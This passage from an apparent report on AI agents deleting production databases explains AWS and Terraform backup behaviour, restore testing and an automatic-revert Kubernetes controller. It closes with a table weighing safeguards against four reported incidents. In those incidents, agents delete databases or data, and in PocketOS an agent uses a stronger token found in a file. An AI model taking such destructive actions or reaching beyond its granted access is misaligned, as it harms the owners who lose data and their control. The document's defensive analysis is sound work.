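If the deletion goes ahead, recovery depends on the kind of backup. For an ordinary AWS database, the AWS rules are as follows:

| Backup | After someone deletes the database |
|---|---|
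| Automated backups in the same region | Deleted, unless the request says to keep them |
| Automated backups copied to another region | Kept, whatever the request says |
| Final snapshot | Exists only if the request asked for one |
| Manual snapshots | Kept |

AWS's documentation is inconsistent about automated backups. According to the reference for the deletion request, AWS removes them immediately by default, but according to an AWS help article, it keeps them for the configured retention period. An owner should set the option explicitly rather than rely on either statement.

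Terraform's AWS provider also deletes an RDS database's automated backups by default when it deletes the database. In GitLab's *Turn off delete_automated_backups on RDS instances*, an engineer calls this "surprising" and warns that it affects users who thought they had backups. The issue proposes keeping the backups in GitLab's own deployment tools, so that a team could recover if Terraform deleted a database by mistake. The reason it gives for leaving the default alone is that AWS charges for backups it keeps.

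The database defined by the three-line block at the start of this report may have no automated backups. According to OpenFabr, the provider's default retention period is 0 days, which means that AWS doesn't make automated backups.

A final snapshot is a copy of a database that AWS takes just before deleting it. The deletion request includes one by default, but the caller has to name it, so a request that contains only the database's name fails. An agent can fix that error by making up a snapshot name, which leaves a backup, or by adding `--skip-final-snapshot`, which deletes the database without one.

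Popular examples use the second fix. The basic example in OpenFabr's copy of the Terraform documentation skips the final snapshot, and so does the one in Pulumi's *aws.rds.Instance* (2025). This setting makes sense for a demonstration database that the reader will soon delete, but an agent that copies it for a live shop disables the final snapshot months before anyone deletes the database.

AWS also can't take a final snapshot of some broken databases. If a database's status is `failed`, for example, AWS allows the deletion only when the caller skips the snapshot. An agent is most likely to delete and recreate a database when it is broken, so it should look for a recent manual snapshot first.

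Automated backups retained after a database is deleted still expire on their usual schedule, according to AWS. With a seven-day retention period, a team that discovers the deletion after ten days would have none left. A final snapshot doesn't expire, so AWS recommends taking one even when keeping the automated backups.

Someone can also delete the surviving backups. AWS's *Deleting retained automated backups* shows that the website requires the user to type "delete me", but the command line requires only one command with the old database's identifier. An agent asked to reduce the monthly bill might see backups of a database that no longer exists and remove them as waste.

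A read replica, a second database that continuously copies the first, can also help. AWS says that if someone deletes the original, it turns each replica in the same region into an independent database. But a replica also copies mistakes, so a dropped table soon disappears from both. If the replica is in the same state file as the original, `terraform destroy` deletes it as well.

### Delays, backups in another account and restore tests

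A delay like the one Railway introduced gives the owner time to notice a deletion while it is still easy to undo. An AWS customer can create a similar delay by blocking all access to a database and deleting it a week later if nobody complains, though the customer still pays for the database during that week. A delay can also conflict with a legal duty to erase personal data promptly, and it doesn't help if nobody notices the loss until the delay is over.

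Backups in another account protect against a login that can delete everything in the first one. The backup job copies each snapshot to an account where neither the agent nor the pipeline can delete anything. The copy should use an encryption key that belongs to the second account, because no one can read the backup if its key is deleted. The owner pays for the extra storage and may still lose whatever changed since the last copy, which could be almost a full day of data if the job runs once a night.

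Grigorev now has backups outside Terraform's control, including copies in S3 with versioning turned on. These would survive another `terraform destroy`. He doesn't mention a second account in his post-mortem, so an agent using his full login might still be able to delete them with a direct command.

Grigorev also tests every night whether he can restore the data. AWS makes its automated backup at 2 AM. About an hour later, a program creates a new database from that backup, which takes 20 to 30 minutes. A second program counts the rows in one table to check that the database works, then stops the database. The previous day's copy is deleted last, so there is always a recent copy that he can start if production fails. Because the copy isn't running, he pays for its storage but not for computing.

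The test would reveal a missing or unreadable backup, but the row count can look normal even when the newest records are missing. The shop could catch that by comparing the date of the latest order in the copy with the date of the latest order in production.

The nightly job also needs permission to delete a database, because it removes the old copy. Given the wrong identifier, it could delete the production database even with no agent involved. The owner can restrict the job's role to databases with a particular label and keep that label off the production database.

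### Reverting a Kubernetes change automatically

Some changes can be tried in production and reversed within seconds if they make things worse. Odmark, Rubin and van der Vyver (2026), in *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations*, describe a controller that does this for an agent:

1. The agent asks to change an object in the cluster.
2. The controller saves the object's current version, then makes the change.
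3. For a short period, the controller watches measures of service quality.
4. If they get worse, it restores the saved version and gives the agent a brief reason.

After two reverts in the same incident, the next attempt has to wait for human review. The controller handles only Deployments, ConfigMaps (which hold settings) and Secrets (which hold passwords and keys). It saves one object at a time, not the whole cluster. Changes to several objects at once need approval beforehand. In the experiments, a program simulated this approval.

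In the May 2026 study, Odmark and colleagues introduced faults into a cluster and tested whether an agent did better when it could read reports of similar past incidents. Each run received a score between 0 and 1 for detecting, diagnosing and fixing the fault without causing new problems. The study didn't measure how well the reverts work.

| Fault | With past reports | Without | Clearly more than chance? |
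|---|---|---|---|
| Missing key in a Secret | 0.863 | 0.805 | Yes |
| Processor limit too low | 0.682 | 0.592 | No |
| Wrong readiness check | 0.858 | 0.889 | No |
| All three, 60 runs each way | 0.801 | 0.762 | No |

When the researchers repeated the processor test 40 times with the reports and 40 times without, the agent scored slightly lower with them. Many of the reports it received were about memory limits, which need a different fix. Giving an agent a report of an earlier deletion may also help only if the new situation closely resembles the old one.

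The controller was on in every comparison, and the paper doesn't report how often it reverted a change or how often service recovered afterwards. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that automatic reverts reduce damage, although the controller's design is sensible for the objects it covers.

Restoring a Deployment doesn't restore data. If an agent's new version of the shop's program deletes old orders when it starts, the controller can bring back the earlier version, but the orders remain deleted. Restoring the Deployment also doesn't bring back a cloud disk that disappears after someone deletes its claim, or undo emails the faulty version has already sent.

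The controller also detects only harm that affects its measures during the period it watches. Deleting every backup of the orders database wouldn't slow the site or cause errors, so even if the controller covered such changes, it would accept this one.

### Which safeguards would have helped in the four cases

The table at the end of this section shows how the main safeguards might have affected the four reported deletions. Its entries are inferences from the published accounts, not findings by the companies or investigators. They assume that the safeguard was set up properly and that the agent didn't turn it off.

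Most entries for Cost Explorer are "unknown" because nobody has published what the environment contained or which commands Kiro used. The entry for the restricted role is an exception because Amazon blames the incident on a misconfigured role. Amazon's later requirement for peer review isn't in the table because it relies on a person's judgment.

A restricted role would not have helped PocketOS, because the agent found a stronger token in a file. Separate accounts for staging and production might have helped, but only if the agent couldn't have found a production token from the staging project. It is also unclear whether deletion protection would have helped, because the token's broad access might have let the agent switch it off.

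The Terraform safeguards wouldn't have applied to PocketOS or Replit, because neither agent used Terraform. For Replit, the safeguard in the first row would be separate development and production databases, which the company has since introduced. Deletion protection and a delay on deleting a database wouldn't have helped there, because the agent deleted data inside the database rather than the database itself. Replit's own backups did help Lemkin, though they weren't in another account.

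| Safeguard | DataTalks.Club | AWS Cost Explorer | PocketOS | Replit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate accounts for each project and environment | Likely to have stopped it | Unknown | Unknown | Likely to have stopped it |
| Agent role without delete permission | Likely to have stopped it | Likely to have stopped it | No use | Likely to have stopped it |
| Shared remote state | Likely to have stopped it | Unknown | No use | No use |
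| Saved plan with the automatic check | Likely to have stopped it | Unknown | No use | No use |
| `prevent_destroy` on the database | Likely to have stopped it | Unknown | No use | No use |
| Provider's deletion protection | Likely to have saved the database, but not the rest | Unknown | Unknown | No use |
| Delayed deletion | Likely to have eased recovery | Unknown | Likely to have eased recovery | No use |
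| Tested backups that survive the deletion | Likely to have eased recovery | Unknown | Likely to have eased recovery | Likely to have eased recovery |
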